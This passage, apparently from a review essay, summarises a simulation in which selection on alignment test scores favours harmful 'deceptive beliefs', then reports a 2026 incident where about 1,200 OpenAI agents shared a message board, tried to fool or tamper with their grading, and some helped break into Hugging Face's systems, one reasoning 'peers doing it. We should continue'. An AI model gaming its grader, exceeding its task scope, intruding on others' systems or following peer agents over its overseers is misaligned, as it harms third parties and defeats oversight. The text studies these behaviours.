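Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores had more descendants. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm. When scores had no relation to true value, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% of the total to about 35%. When scores matched true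 value perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs.

In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection may not account for all of this increase, because the other clusters could also supply some beliefs that scored well but did harm. Under the strongest selection, allowing mutations raised test scores from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value stayed slightly negative.

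Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and true value fell. Making evaluators better at recognizing true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. The simulated models were lists of numbers that could not reason about the test, so the simulation shows that selection can favour apparent alignment without any intention to deceive. However, the percentages are weak evidence about real systems.

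### Conduct that spread between agents

In July 2026, misconduct spread among OpenAI's agents during a test of their abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organization Redwood Research published an investigation in August. According to Lo and Zhao, roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

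The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a shared message board. Chassang quotes passages from the investigation that suggest how conduct spread among them. An early agent posted its findings along with a mistaken idea of how the task was graded, and a later agent accepted the mistake and went on to organize hundreds of others. One agent recognized that its next step was outside the task's intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI's account, another agent called the same kind of conduct "clearly unethical" and declined to join in.

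The agents in this incident did not make full copies of themselves, so no lineage grew relative to another. Instead, ideas spread through text that agents wrote and read. Controlling which models reproduce, as breeders do with animals, would not have prevented this, which weakens Boudry's comparison with domestication. But he may still be right that these systems lack drives of their own, since agents can adopt bad conduct from one another without any wish to survive.

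The agent that continued because its peers did resembles the people who went through a red light after watching others do so. In both cases the example of peers competed with a rule from an authority. Still, agents built on similar models and stuck on similar tasks might have reached the same decision independently, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be why it acted. To test for peer influence, investigators would need to compare agents that could read the board with otherwise identical agents that could not.

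One incident shows that misconduct can spread among hundreds of agents despite their training, but not how often this happens, whether good conduct spreads as easily, or whether agents would keep a bad habit after leaving the group. The agent that declined to join in is some evidence that deference can survive when other agents misbehave, but its refusal did not stop them. Chassang recommends training agents to refuse to take part in misconduct, and also to recognize it in other agents and report it to humans.
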